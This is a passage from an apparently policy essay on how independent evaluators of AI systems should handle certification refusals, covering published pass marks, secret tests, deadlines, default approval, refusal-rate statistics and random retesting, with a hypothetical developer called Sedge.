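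The IVOs in SB 813 and the federal bills have no veto, so these limits hardly affect them. A law that let a private evaluator alone block a release would be at much greater legal risk, unless an official could overturn the refusal before it ruined the developer. The official would also have to look at the evidence, because an agency that confirmed every refusal without doing so wouldn't help Sedge, though it might satisfy a court.

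### What to publish and what to leave to judgment

It would be better to prevent wrongful refusals than to appeal against them, most obviously by publishing the criteria in advance. ISO/IEC 17065 already requires evaluators to test products against specified standards. If a standard needs explaining, impartial and competent people must write the explanation, and the evaluator must provide it on request. For AI, the explanation should include the pass mark. If a developer knows that 3 failures in 1,000 attempts are acceptable and 10 are not, it can test its system itself before paying an evaluator.

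The tests themselves should stay secret. A fixed list of tests also has a disadvantage, which a second experiment in Gujarat helps to measure. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that experiment, in which the researchers who had reformed the state's pollution audits studied the regulator's own inspectors.

The researchers studied 960 plants. For half of them, they roughly doubled the number of inspections and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where those inspectors went. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

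The researchers then used the inspection records to model how officials normally chose which plants to visit. Officials inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using the model, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

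The threefold figure comes from the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. The officials were public employees whom the plants didn't choose or pay. An AI evaluator with the same freedom might avoid looking where a good client has problems.

Still, the trial is a good argument against making AI evaluators follow a script. An evaluator that notices something odd should be free to spend a week on it. The trial doesn't support a secret pass mark or an unlimited timetable, since it tested only the freedom to decide where to look. A sensible rule would fix the pass mark and the deadline but let the evaluator choose most of what to test. It should also require the evaluator to repeat any unplanned test that leads to a refusal, so that a product isn't refused over one strange answer.

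### Deadlines and approval by default

A deadline needs a consequence, and the strongest is automatic approval. Under the German law, a developer that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions must send its plan to the authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. American drug companies can likewise start a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects.

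Both rules cover limited, supervised trials before the product goes on sale. Automatic approval is much riskier for a full release. Under the assumption used earlier for Birch, that a wrongful approval does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, approval by default is worthwhile only if fewer than about 9% of the delayed systems are unsafe. The delayed systems may well be worse than average, because complicated and suspicious cases take longer. A dishonest developer could also send thousands of pages just before the deadline so that time runs out before anyone can review them.

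English planning law has a safer default. If a local council doesn't decide on an ordinary building application within eight weeks, the applicant can appeal as though the council had refused it, but can't start building just because the decision is late. For AI, a missed deadline could move the case to an assigned second evaluator and entitle the developer to a refund. This would get Sedge out of the queue without putting an untested system into hospitals.

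Evaluators can avoid almost any deadline by repeatedly asking for more information and pausing the deadline each time. The rules could give them two weeks to list everything missing from an application, and then let them pause the deadline only for problems that the tests reveal. Sedge would have to answer promptly too.

A refused developer could also gather evidence through a supervised trial. Sedge might run its system in two hospitals for three months, with a doctor checking every answer. If the system did well, Sedge could use the results in its appeal. Authorities shouldn't allow such a trial where one failure could kill many people.

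### Counting and rechecking refusals

SB 813 doesn't require refusal rates to be published. Publishing them would be cheap, but a refusal rate alone is easy to misread. An evaluator that refuses 30% of systems may be too strict, or it may attract developers that others have turned away. An evaluator can also lower its refusal rate by persuading developers to withdraw before it decides. The published figures should therefore include withdrawals and waiting times.

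Random assignment would make refusal rates much more informative. Suppose a neutral body randomly assigns 50 systems each to Alder and Birch, and Alder refuses 5 while Birch refuses 15. If they were equally strict, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. The accreditor would have strong evidence that Birch is stricter, but wouldn't know which of them is right. With only about five frontier labs, collecting enough cases for the most advanced models would take years, so random assignment works best for ordinary products like Sedge's.

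Retesting refused systems would show whether the developer or the evaluator is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 kettles, the evaluator refused 84 designs, of which 48 were safe. An accreditor that retested 20 of the 84 at random should find about 11 safe ones, more than enough to reveal a serious problem. Rechecks usually concentrate on approved products, because those can hurt people, so they miss wrongful refusals.

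For AI systems, the accreditor should give each retest to a different evaluator, keep the first result secret until the retest is finished, and pay for it from a common fund. If the retest clears the system, the developer should get its certificate at once, provided it hasn't changed the system since. Sedge would need to be among the first cases chosen.
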